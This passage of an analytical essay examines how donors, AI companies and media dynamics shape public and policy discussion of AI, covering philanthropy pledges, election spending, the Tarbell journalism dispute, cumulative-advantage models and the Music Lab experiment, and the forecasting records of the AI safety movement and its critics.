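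The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, already holds 26% of the company. The stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025, more than the endowment of the Gates Foundation, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). The stake and the two Anthropic pledges total about $317 billion. Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014 across all its causes, including global health and animal welfare.

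Most of this wealth is in shares, which could lose value before anyone sells them, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. The only detailed example Anthropic has given of what its fund might do concerns workers whose jobs are at risk from AI. Its president, Daniela Amodei, has said she expects the company's success to lead to more giving for disease research. But if the co-founders gave even 1% of their pledge to AI safety each year, that would be $1.1 billion, more than all philanthropists together seem to have given the field in 2024.

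The new money could make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, many of whom will become millionaires, and Olson reports that about half of the employees use its donation-matching scheme. The company offered to match early recruits' gifts at three to one. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in July that his organisation might grow a lot but that he didn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

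Several thousand new donors may still hold similar views, though, because they work for the same company, will often ask the same advisers for help, and in many cases already have friends in effective altruism. Their wealth is also linked to that of the older donors. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake to a non-profit last year so that they wouldn't profit personally. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in January 2025.

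Many of the likely donors to a research group that criticises Anthropic could then own Anthropic shares. A donor who has already sold the shares has less reason to mind the criticism, but may still feel loyal to the company. AI safety researchers already have this problem with company grants, and the new wealth could extend it to gifts from people who have left the industry.

### A company's fund compared with a foundation

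Anthropic will own its fund outright, as a limited liability company (LLC), a legal form that Mark Zuckerberg and other technology billionaires also use for their giving. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, and AFP asked specialists in philanthropy how such a company differs from a traditional foundation under American law:

| | LLC owned by the company | Private foundation |
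| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | The company decides | The foundation's own board decides |
| Payout | No minimum | At least 5% of the endowment's value each year |
| Disclosure | Voluntary | Public tax return each year |
| Tax | A deduction only when shares reach a public charity | Donors can usually deduct gifts to the foundation |
| Uses | Grants, investments and payments to individuals | Mainly charitable grants |

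The payout rule would require a foundation with $75 billion to spend about $3.75 billion a year, whereas Anthropic's fund could wait as long as the company liked. The difference in control can be smaller than it looks, because a rich founder often dominates a foundation's board too.

Anthropic says it chose an LLC so that it could switch between forms of giving, and it has promised to report on the fund's activities. It has also ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, accused the company of trying to win public favour "while still holding control and resisting disclosure". Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, thought the announcement described an intention more than an action, and pointed out that it didn't specify the goals.

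OpenAI's non-profit foundation formally has authority over the company because it can appoint the company's board. This gives it more formal independence than Anthropic's fund will have. But almost all the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so severely restraining the company would also shrink its own grant budget. The foundation has committed $1 billion to grants, less than 1% of the value of its stake.

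### Money for elections

Donors can also try to influence who makes policy. In the 2026 American elections, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. The combined $90 million is nearly half of what the philanthropic funder Coefficient gave to AI groups in almost two years.

These are gifts from two sources, not totals for the two sides, and part of the Brockmans' money went to a pro-Trump fund with wider aims. Still, the most prominent donors were on opposite sides, which is hard to reconcile with the view that one network sets the terms, unless politics is treated as an exception.

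Public First Action also spends money to persuade people who distrust its usual allies. In July 2026 it announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and other conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Leicht had recommended groups with a clear political identity, because a party listens more readily to people it regards as its own. He also warned that faking such an identity rarely works, so a project that depends on an existing group's money will have to convince conservatives that its identity is real.

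### Critics inside the movement

The most detailed criticism of the donors comes from people who know them. Transformer argued that a small, homogeneous community is doing much of society's preparation for powerful AI, and that its members may mistake groupthink for truth. Funders, researchers and company employees in Berkeley, San Francisco and London often share offices and friends, and some are married to each other. Most of Transformer's sources thought people handled these conflicts of interest in good faith.

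As the article disclosed, Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. A publication can evidently criticise its donor's circle and keep operating, which counts against the crudest version of the theory, in which donors punish dissent. But Coefficient has publicly said similar things about itself, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks. An article arguing that Coefficient's whole approach to AI was a mistake would be a harder test of whether donors tolerate dissent.

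Other members of the effective altruism movement complain that the staff who assess grants at the main AI safety funders have hardly any experience of grant-making outside the movement, and that they decide informally, without giving applicants written criteria. Years of experience may teach funders of AI policy work little about which grants succeed, because they may never learn whether a paper made a catastrophe less likely, whereas a funder of malaria nets can check whether fewer people catch malaria. The critics argue that, in these conditions, staff with a background in research are likely to favour research over political campaigning without noticing.

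The critics recommend the scoring systems that many governments and foundations use. A funder publishes its goals, assigns points to each, and explains any decision that departs from the score. This would make it easier to see whether donors were rejecting people for their views. It might also make the field more conventional, since most foundations in 2010 would probably have given a low score to a small group worried about machines that didn't yet exist.

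More recently, some people in the movement have come to fear that donations from Anthropic's employees will help groups whose work suits the company, such as those that improve its safety tests, grow quickly, while groups that want to halt its research stay poor. Nobody would have to arrange this, because it would follow from thousands of employees each giving to work they found sensible. Those who make this argument admit that Anthropic's staff disagree with one another and that government money could counterbalance theirs. They propose testing the prediction by checking whether groups that call for binding limits on AI companies grow more slowly than the rest of the field over the next five years. It is still untested, since money from Anthropic's staff has barely begun to arrive.

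Anthropic's leaders play down the company's connection with effective altruism. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the movement's main web forum, collects some of their statements. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she didn't identify with the term and thought it "a bit outdated". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that "it's not a theme of the organization". The post contrasts these remarks with the family and career ties between the company and the movement. The remarks could still be sincere, because people often keep the friends and habits of a movement after they stop using its name. But the ties are better evidence than the label of where an organisation's money and staff come from.

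### Conservative critics and the Tarbell dispute

Conservative journalists and campaigners have drawn harsher conclusions from some of the same facts. Much of the argument has been about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places fellows in newsrooms to report on AI, typically for nine months. According to its Manifund fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, Tarbell had 16 fellows a year and planned to have 20 in 2026. It was seeking another $6.4 million and wanted every major newsroom to have reporters who deeply understand the large-scale risks of advanced AI.

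The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* pointed out that Open Philanthropy was Tarbell's largest donor. The article conceded that some fellows had written positive stories about AI, but argued that negative headlines often match the concerns of effective altruists. It also noted that negative headlines attract more readers. This weakens its argument, because editors would have a reason to print them no matter who paid the reporter.

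The centre has more donors than this suggests. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists 11 between 2023 and 2025, including the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the family foundation of Robert and Virginia Shiller, but doesn't give the amounts. At least four of the 11 specialise in effective altruism or AI risk. The guide also lists Transformer as one of Tarbell's projects.

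Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported that in late 2025 OpenAI complained about an NBC article published that October. Tarbell had supported the reporting for the article, which mentioned the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 call for a pause in AI training. OpenAI's representatives pointed out that the institute was also one of Tarbell's donors. NBC then added a disclosure to the article, according to a passage of Semafor's report quoted by Talking Biz News. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor.

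Tarbell replied that it keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write, and that attempts to discredit its journalists proved why its work was needed. OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the connection. But the missing disclosure doesn't show that the donor affected the article, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want the coverage discredited.

A firewall protects fellows only after they are hired, so it doesn't show whether the programme selects people who already share its donors' concerns. Tarbell has advertised for applicants who are worried about the potential risks of advanced AI. An editor could reasonably defend this, since health reporters are usually worried about disease. Still, reporters who worry mainly about catastrophe may give less space to other problems, such as data centres' electricity use, even if everything they write is true.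 Testing this would require comparing the fellows' stories with those of other reporters on the same beat in the same newsrooms.

The criticism widened in 2026 as relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration deteriorated. Crozier (2026) argued in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of the company were backing organisations that warn of AI's dangers. The word "allies" is imprecise, because although Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, he and Tuna were funding AI safety work years before the company existed. The shared funding therefore doesn't show that Anthropic is directing the warnings.

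*The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative campaign group Bull Moose Project, goes further and accuses wealthy donors of using front groups and "captive think tanks" to hide their political aims behind talk of safety. It says that Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving has made $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats. It puts Coefficient's grants at $3.9 billion, less than half the total Pollard reports, which is a reason for caution about its other numbers. Donations to Democrats also may have little to do with AI. But the group's basic complaint, that conservatives rarely get money from this network, matches what Coefficient said about Good Ventures.

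Support for conservatives also draws suspicion. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from a group called Humans First asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful new models before their release. Effective altruists had a part in the group's origins, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that some of the president's allies wondered whether it was "astroturf", a paid campaign that poses as a popular one. The signatories may well have meant what they signed, since Bannon and his followers have their own reasons to distrust large technology companies.

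## The view that attention concentrates without anyone's design

Even if no company or donor had ever favoured one commentator over another, a few writers, podcasts and forums would probably have most of the audience for commentary on AI, because people decide what to read partly by seeing what others read. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, meaning that being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead.

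Hybrid Horizons' undated essay *The Singularity Already Happened* comes close to this view. Its author names five men who dominate discussion of AI's future: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and the researchers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They disagree about when very powerful AI will arrive, or whether the idea makes sense, but the same five keep answering these questions. The author thinks they moved into a space that parliaments, universities and trade unions had already left empty, and doesn't accuse them of shutting anyone out. That explanation may be right, but attention could concentrate even where those institutions were working well.

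### Two newsletters

In a simple model, two equally good newsletters, A and B, start with one reader each. Every new reader picks a newsletter with probability equal to its share of existing readers. The first newcomer is equally likely to pick either. If she picks A, A then has two readers and B has one, so the next newcomer picks A with probability 2/3.

After two newcomers, A leads 3–1 with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. B leads 3–1 with the same probability, and the remaining 1/3 is a 2–2 tie. In general, after n newcomers, A has each number of readers from 1 to n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1).

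Each order in which k newcomers pick A and n − k pick B has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the probability that exactly k newcomers pick A is the product of the two expressions, 1/(n + 1).

In the long run, A's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. It falls below 25% a quarter of the time and above 75% another quarter, so half the time one newsletter ends up with at least three quarters of the readers. Someone who compared only the final audiences would probably conclude that the larger one was much better.

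Early luck soon becomes hard to reverse. If A leads by 9–1 after eight newcomers, B has a 1 in 512 chance of ending up with the larger audience. Adding competitors doesn't even out the audiences. With ten equally good newsletters, the largest ends up with 29% of the readers on average and the smallest with 1%.

Quality matters in this kind of model, but its effect is slow. Suppose A is slightly better, so that each of its readers attracts newcomers 10% more strongly than each of B's. A will eventually have nearly all the readers, but when the two newsletters have 10,000 readers between them, B is still ahead about 30% of the time.

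How far attention concentrates depends on how strongly readers follow one another. If they ignored each other, two equally good newsletters would end up with nearly equal audiences. If they favoured the leader more than in proportion to its size, one newsletter could take almost every new reader.

### The Music Lab experiment

Nobody can rerun history to check whether a famous writer would become famous again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this by running several copies of the same market in parallel. Their website, Music Lab, let visitors listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them free. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of them Americans under 25.

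A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site assigned the rest at random to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

Salganik and his co-authors ran the experiment twice. In the first run, all 7,149 participants saw the songs in a grid, in random order. The second run had 7,192 participants, and those in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Each world had about 700 people and each independent group about 1,400.

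In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose alone. Inequality rose from the first experiment to the second, when the ranking made popularity more obvious. Some of that increase may have come from position, since people often click on whatever comes first. On a website that ranks by popularity, though, both effects occur together.

The hits also differed across the eight worlds. Any two groups of 700 people will differ a little by chance, so Salganik and colleagues split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times to measure how much. The worlds differed by significantly more than the halves did. Quality still had some effect. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

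Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger outside the laboratory, where critics and advertisers also influence choices and people can talk to one another. But choosing a song is a trivial decision, and the typical participant listened to one song and downloaded none. A congressional aide who relies on a bad newsletter may suffer for it, so she has more reason to judge its quality for herself.

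In the experiment, "quality" also means only what people like when nobody influences them, so a newsletter could be high quality in this sense and still be wrong about AI.

### How commentators get ahead

Speed probably matters a great deal in commentary on AI. When a company releases a model or an executive publishes a long essay, readers want an explanation the same day. Whoever provides it gets the links, and slower writers then have to respond to that explanation as well as to the release or essay itself.

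Forums can strengthen the effect. LessWrong ranks recent posts partly by votes and gives more weight to the votes of established members, so it resembles the second Music Lab experiment more than the first. Authors keep their reputations after their posts drop off the front page. Newsletter writers also recommend one another to new subscribers, which helps writers already known to their peers.

Access to company staff works in a similar way. Executives have time for only a few interviews and prefer shows that people watch. The talk show TBPN started in March 2025 and within about a year had interviewed Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Guests like these bring viewers, who help attract more guests.

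Journalists have their own reasons to return to the same people. In the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, British technology reporters said that finding a new source takes time and may not produce a usable quote. One said that when somebody speaks well, "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long". Some admitted reusing quotes from other outlets' articles, so a single interview can put an expert in several articles.

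### Who the news quotes

The same researchers took the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, and counted how often major news outlets had mentioned them up to September 2019. Ten people received 77% of the mentions in Britain, and ten received 70% in the United States. More than half of the academics in each country had no mentions at all. The researchers found no significant relationship between how often other academics cited someone and how often the news mentioned them.

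This looks like cumulative advantage, but the mentions are more concentrated than the simplest version would produce. If 150 people start with the equivalent of one mention each and the newsletter rule applies, the top ten should end up with about 24% of mentions on average. Journalists may follow each other more closely than the rule assumes, or some academics may have had a head start. The second explanation has some support, because links to industry predicted mentions better than anything else the Reuters Institute measured. The 16% of academics with such links had 65% of the mentions. Company press offices may have promoted them, or companies may have hired people who were already famous.

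More recent figures cover company leaders. The media-monitoring firm CARMA studied 12,000 articles from 2025, and CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* gives each leader's share of the coverage that AI leaders received. The last column shows what the newsletter model would give six equal competitors, on average:

| Leader | Share of leaders' coverage, 2025 | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 33% | 41% |
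| Elon Musk (xAI) | 27% | 24% |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | 13% | 16% |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 9% | 10% |
| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | 5% | 6% |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 4% | 3% |

The match is surprisingly close, but it's weak evidence because many processes produce a similar pattern. For example, reporters would produce one by covering whatever is most newsworthy.

Later coverage fits the model less well. Under the model, someone in last place after thousands of articles should almost never move up much. Yet *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), CARMA's study of 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026, found that Amodei's visibility rose dramatically after Anthropic clashed with the US government over export controls and military AI. That event moved him up, but he already ran a frontier company. An outside analyst with 4% of the attention, or far less, can't usually start a public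 dispute with the Pentagon.

Chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in those articles. Sanchis also reports a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries, who ranked chief executives among the least trusted sources of information on AI and academics as the most trusted. The press seems to quote executives because their decisions are news, not because readers believe them. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI complains of the executives' "celebrity status" and argues that technical staff have more power over how AI turns out.

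German press coverage is a counterexample. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues examined coverage of text-generating AI in ten German newspapers and magazines from November 2022 to April 2024. They counted 1,247 appearances by people quoted on the subject. Only 17% of these people appeared in more than one article. Musk appeared 33 times and Altman 32, together about 5% of the total. Businesspeople and scientists each accounted for about 30%.

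The German study included everyone quoted, such as teachers and other ChatGPT users, whereas the Reuters Institute researchers followed only leading academics over several decades. Both results could be right, because a few leading academics may stand out among the many people whom the press quotes once. But the German figures count against the idea that a handful of voices crowd out everyone else in the news.

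Reporters can also keep quoting the same kind of person even when the names change. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles from early 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. She argues that choices like these create a feedback loop. But her figures would look much the same if past coverage had no effect on whom reporters quoted and technology companies just had better press offices.

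### Buying an audience

A company can buy a show or newsletter however it gained its audience. On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, its first purchase of a media company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley’s favourite tech talk show* (2026). The show had about 70,000 viewers per episode and expected to earn roughly $30 million that year, mostly from advertising, according to *Financial Times* figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Media Expansion*. That is over $400 a year per viewer. Advertisers don't pay that much to reach 70,000 ordinary viewers, so they were presumably paying to reach founders, investors and executives.

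In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions. Altman said he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on the company. But they now report to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, and will help with the company's marketing. Fortune (2026) reported that many people doubted the show could stay independent under him. TBPN already had commercial ties to the industry it covered. Net Influencer's *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN to expand AI communications strategy* lists Google's Gemini among the show's sponsors.

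Other arrangements don't involve ownership. Katz (2026) explains in *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?* that Google pays CNN for permission to train its AI on the network's journalism. Such a deal gives a newsroom's managers a reason to care about Google's goodwill, though it doesn't buy favourable coverage. Tani (2026) reports in *CEO’s podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* that an AI podcast by Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, has caused friction at the magazine. The podcast's home page is in the "sponsored" section of the magazine's website.

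Payments to individuals are harder to trace. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by a campaign group in November 2026, identifies more than 80 influencers on X who were "likely" paid to promote articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. That judgement rests largely on patterns in the posts. Most of these carried no disclosure, but one disclosure named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman.

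Spending money doesn't always attract attention. In August 2026 OpenAI took about 30 online creators to a luxury resort in New York State. A Chinese column on the backlash, DoNews' *AI公司请达人说好话，得加钱了* (2026), reports that one guest's video had fewer than 15,000 views in the early days of the dispute, while two videos attacking the trip together had over 500,000. According to the column, one agent now considers adding 20–30% to his clients' usual fees when a large AI company calls.

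### Separating luck from quality and money

Cumulative advantage explains why a few commentators dominate, but not why those particular commentators do. Their early lead could have come from luck, better work, links to a company or a sponsor's money, and the audience figures would look similar in each case.

A newsletter platform could test how much luck affects audience size by repeating the Music Lab experiment. It would hide subscriber counts and recommendations from a random sample of new visitors and see whether their choices were more evenly spread than other visitors'. Researchers could also find pairs of similar posts where a popular writer happened to link to only one. If the writer of the linked post still has a much larger audience than the other writer a year later, the link probably caused much of the difference.

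To test whether quality explains some writers' fame, officials or specialists could rate unsigned articles by well-known and obscure writers, much as Music Lab's independent group judged songs without knowing their popularity. Better still, researchers could score both sets of writers on their past forecasts, since even a careful reader can prefer a well-written article that turns out to be wrong. If the well-known writers did no better, something other than quality would have to explain their fame.

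The best clue to sponsorship's effect is when the money arrived. TBPN had its audience before OpenAI bought it, so the purchase can't explain the show's rise, though earlier sponsors may have helped. The purchase could still affect what viewers hear now. To check, someone could count how often the hosts criticised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the year before April 2026 and in the year after. If criticism of OpenAI fell while criticism of the other two held steady, the purchase would be the most likely explanation. Outsiders can't run this test on undisclosed payments because they don't know when the money arrived.

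## The view that shared opinions reflect evidence and useful coordination

A commentator can also become prominent by being right, and defenders of the present arrangement say this is roughly what happened with AI. The researchers and donors who now have officials' attention expected rapid progress when most people didn't. Those who work with the newest models know things nobody else does. And a small movement with a common plan gets more done than its members would separately. If all this is true, many people give governments similar advice about AI for much the same reason that many doctors give them similar advice about vaccines.

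Even some sceptics accept part of this defence. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) doubts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person at almost everything, will transform the world within a few years. But he thinks the people who expect this have made better forecasts than many of their critics. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in 2021 for the years up to 2026 that has held up well. He was later lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress.

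### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

Todd (2026) makes the fullest case for the movement's record in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, so he has a stake in the result. He compared 18 months of progress with different groups' predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

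| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (median, December 2024) | AI solves a major open maths problem around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
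| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

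On the programming test, Todd's forecast of 23% was well above the average forecasts of the experts, the superforecasters and the public, all of which were further from the result.

Todd started with an article he had published in March 2025, whose numbers he says weren't formal forecasts. He then added five predictions he made that August for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes as a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Three of the five predictions fell within the range he had given, and the other two were much too low. Todd didn't set the panel's questions, so he had less room to pick favourable ones, but he chose the other comparisons after he knew the results. Most of those comparisons concern test scores or revenue, both of which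 rose very fast. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

None of Todd's four groups is the AI safety community, which is a bigger problem for the defence. The community's main representatives in the comparison are Todd himself and *AI 2027*, and neither was chosen at random. His results support the claim that people who expected fast progress forecast best, but they don't show that AI safety organisations as a whole forecast better than, say, AI ethics researchers, whom he didn't score. Even Todd gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open maths problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who did predict it.

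### What other scorers found

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a contest the institute held in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. Subject expertise therefore gave no general advantage, though it may still have helped with AI.

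Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults. The best score was 72% when people made their forecasts. Some predicted about 90% by the end of the year, reasoning that scores climb quickly once they reach that level, but the final figure was nearer 80%.

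*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred on most of the measures that could be checked. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. They were grading their own work, but the result isn't flattering enough to suggest that they went easy on themselves.

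The company leaders' forecasting record looks worse on a small website, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Only one of its five settled predictions came true, and the misses include one each by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, so it was likely to find many failures, and it counts a late success as a miss. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). This covers only one company's code, but it suggests Amodei was too early rather than completely wrong.

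Some prominent sceptics have made poor predictions too. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the claims of Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, and its revenue grew by 22% the following year. Luu discloses that he owns shares in AI companies, mostly through index funds, and does not work for one. Zitron's errors are weak evidence about sceptics who make more careful claims.

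### From forecasting AI to advising governments

Even if the movement did forecast AI better than its critics, several other things would have to be true for this to justify its share of the advice governments receive.

The forecasters' success would support this view only if it came from skill, and anyone who always predicts fast progress will look skilful in a fast period. Todd says nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the previous year's quicker trend would last, and that he often split the difference between it and the slower one. People who extended the quicker trend did better. To tell whether they had good judgement or were just optimistic, a scorer would need to see how they do when progress slows.

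Skill at predicting test scores would also have to carry over to predicting how AI affects society. Company leaders have had to revise their own predictions about this. In August 2026, Altman conceded that AI would take longer to become mainstream than he had expected, because changing people's behaviour "is much harder than the tech nerds realize" (Wright, 2026, *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time Before AI*). Forecasting how dangerous a model will be is a separate problem, because nobody can score predictions of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

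A person who foresees the effects of AI may still not know which law would help, because that depends on how agencies hire, how courts read statutes and how companies respond to fines. A former regulator who has never heard of FrontierMath, a benchmark that tests AI models on mathematics, may understand these better than someone who predicted the models' scores exactly.

Finally, policy involves choosing between things that people value. Two officials might agree that delaying the next generation of models by a year would slightly reduce the risk of a catastrophe and hold up some new medicines. They could still disagree about whether to do it, and a forecasting record wouldn't show which of them was right. The argument therefore needs a further premise, perhaps that most people would make the same trade-off as the movement, or that officials will take only forecasts from it and make the value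 judgments themselves. The second is more plausible, but in practice the advice often comes as a recommendation or a draft bill, which already contains value judgments.

People who agree about the pace of AI still disagree about policy. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take control within six to 12 months and wants development to pause. Amodei also expects AI to speed up its own development, but rejects a pause.

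Williams argues more modestly that no sceptical argument he knows of is decisive, so the chance that the movement is right should weigh heavily in collective decisions. That is a good reason for governments to listen to the movement's forecasts, but not to listen less to anyone else.

### What people close to the models know

In November 2026 the evaluator METR published a report that Anthropic had commissioned. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two years, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help in writing code. METR warned that the estimate was very uncertain. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence because it might have helped competitors.

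The defenders are right that some of the best evidence is inside the companies, but outsiders have to take that evidence on trust. In this case, the report appeared about two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

Company leaders' forecasts also look more impressive than they are, because their accuracy owes more to inside knowledge than to good judgement. A chief executive who predicts the next six months may have already seen the next model, and decides how much to spend on the one after it.

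People who use AI at work know different things. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and who says that what Patel describes "is not what I am seeing at all". Patel had argued for a year and a half that models' weak ability to learn makes them less productive, though he now expects superintelligence by 2030. An engineer at Anthropic can see how fast the models are improving, but the reader knows better how much difference they make in his office.

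### The case for acting together

Coordination helps when officials are short of time. A congressional aide with an hour for AI can do more with five groups that support the same clause than with five that want different ones. Allies can also divide the work, so that one tests models while another studies the law. This was a sensible way to work for a movement that began with few people and faced some of the richest companies in the world.

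Groups can coordinate their actions without coordinating their opinions, for example by backing the same bill while publishing different estimates of the danger. But people who work together every day tend to discuss the same things. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco or reads on technology blogs is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI gets better at improving AI and progress speeds up dramatically. He has come to doubt that this is the right discussion. Many sceptics also take part in it. Naam (2026), for example, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that an intelligence explosion is not imminent.

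### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, who leads a Princeton team that evaluates AI agents, and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is more like electricity or the internet, which transformed society, than like a new species with plans of its own.

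Narayanan and Kapoor think that how quickly people and organisations change limits AI's effects more than the models' abilities do. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials. A model's test scores therefore neither confirm nor refute this view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that readers who had accepted the view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. Anyone who rejected it in 2026 because AI had proved famous theorems might have misunderstood it too.

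They have become more explicit about what would overturn their position. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. He said "We're not AI skeptics" and takes that possibility seriously, but he doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

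In November the two founded a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect models to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, giving the resistance to self-driving cars as an example. In medicine, they would ask how to speed up drug trials instead of just observing that trials are slow. On safety, they want a wide range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and think society's resilience is the most neglected.

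Kapoor and colleagues' main evidence against imminent self-improvement is that AI does much better on tasks whose answers are easy to check. They asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. AI's success in mathematics fits this pattern, because software can check a proof. But AI could greatly speed up research without being able to write a good paper alone, and METR's estimate suggests that it already does. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve, so their view may change.

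### Agreement reached separately and agreement passed along

When many experts agree, an official needs to know how many of them reached their conclusion independently. Suppose she starts with even odds on a claim, and ten analysts tell her it is true. If each analyst carried out a separate study, and each result is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds double ten times, to 1,024 to 1. If the ten analysts relied on only three such studies among them, the odds are 8 to 1. If they all read the same study, the odds are about 2 to 1.

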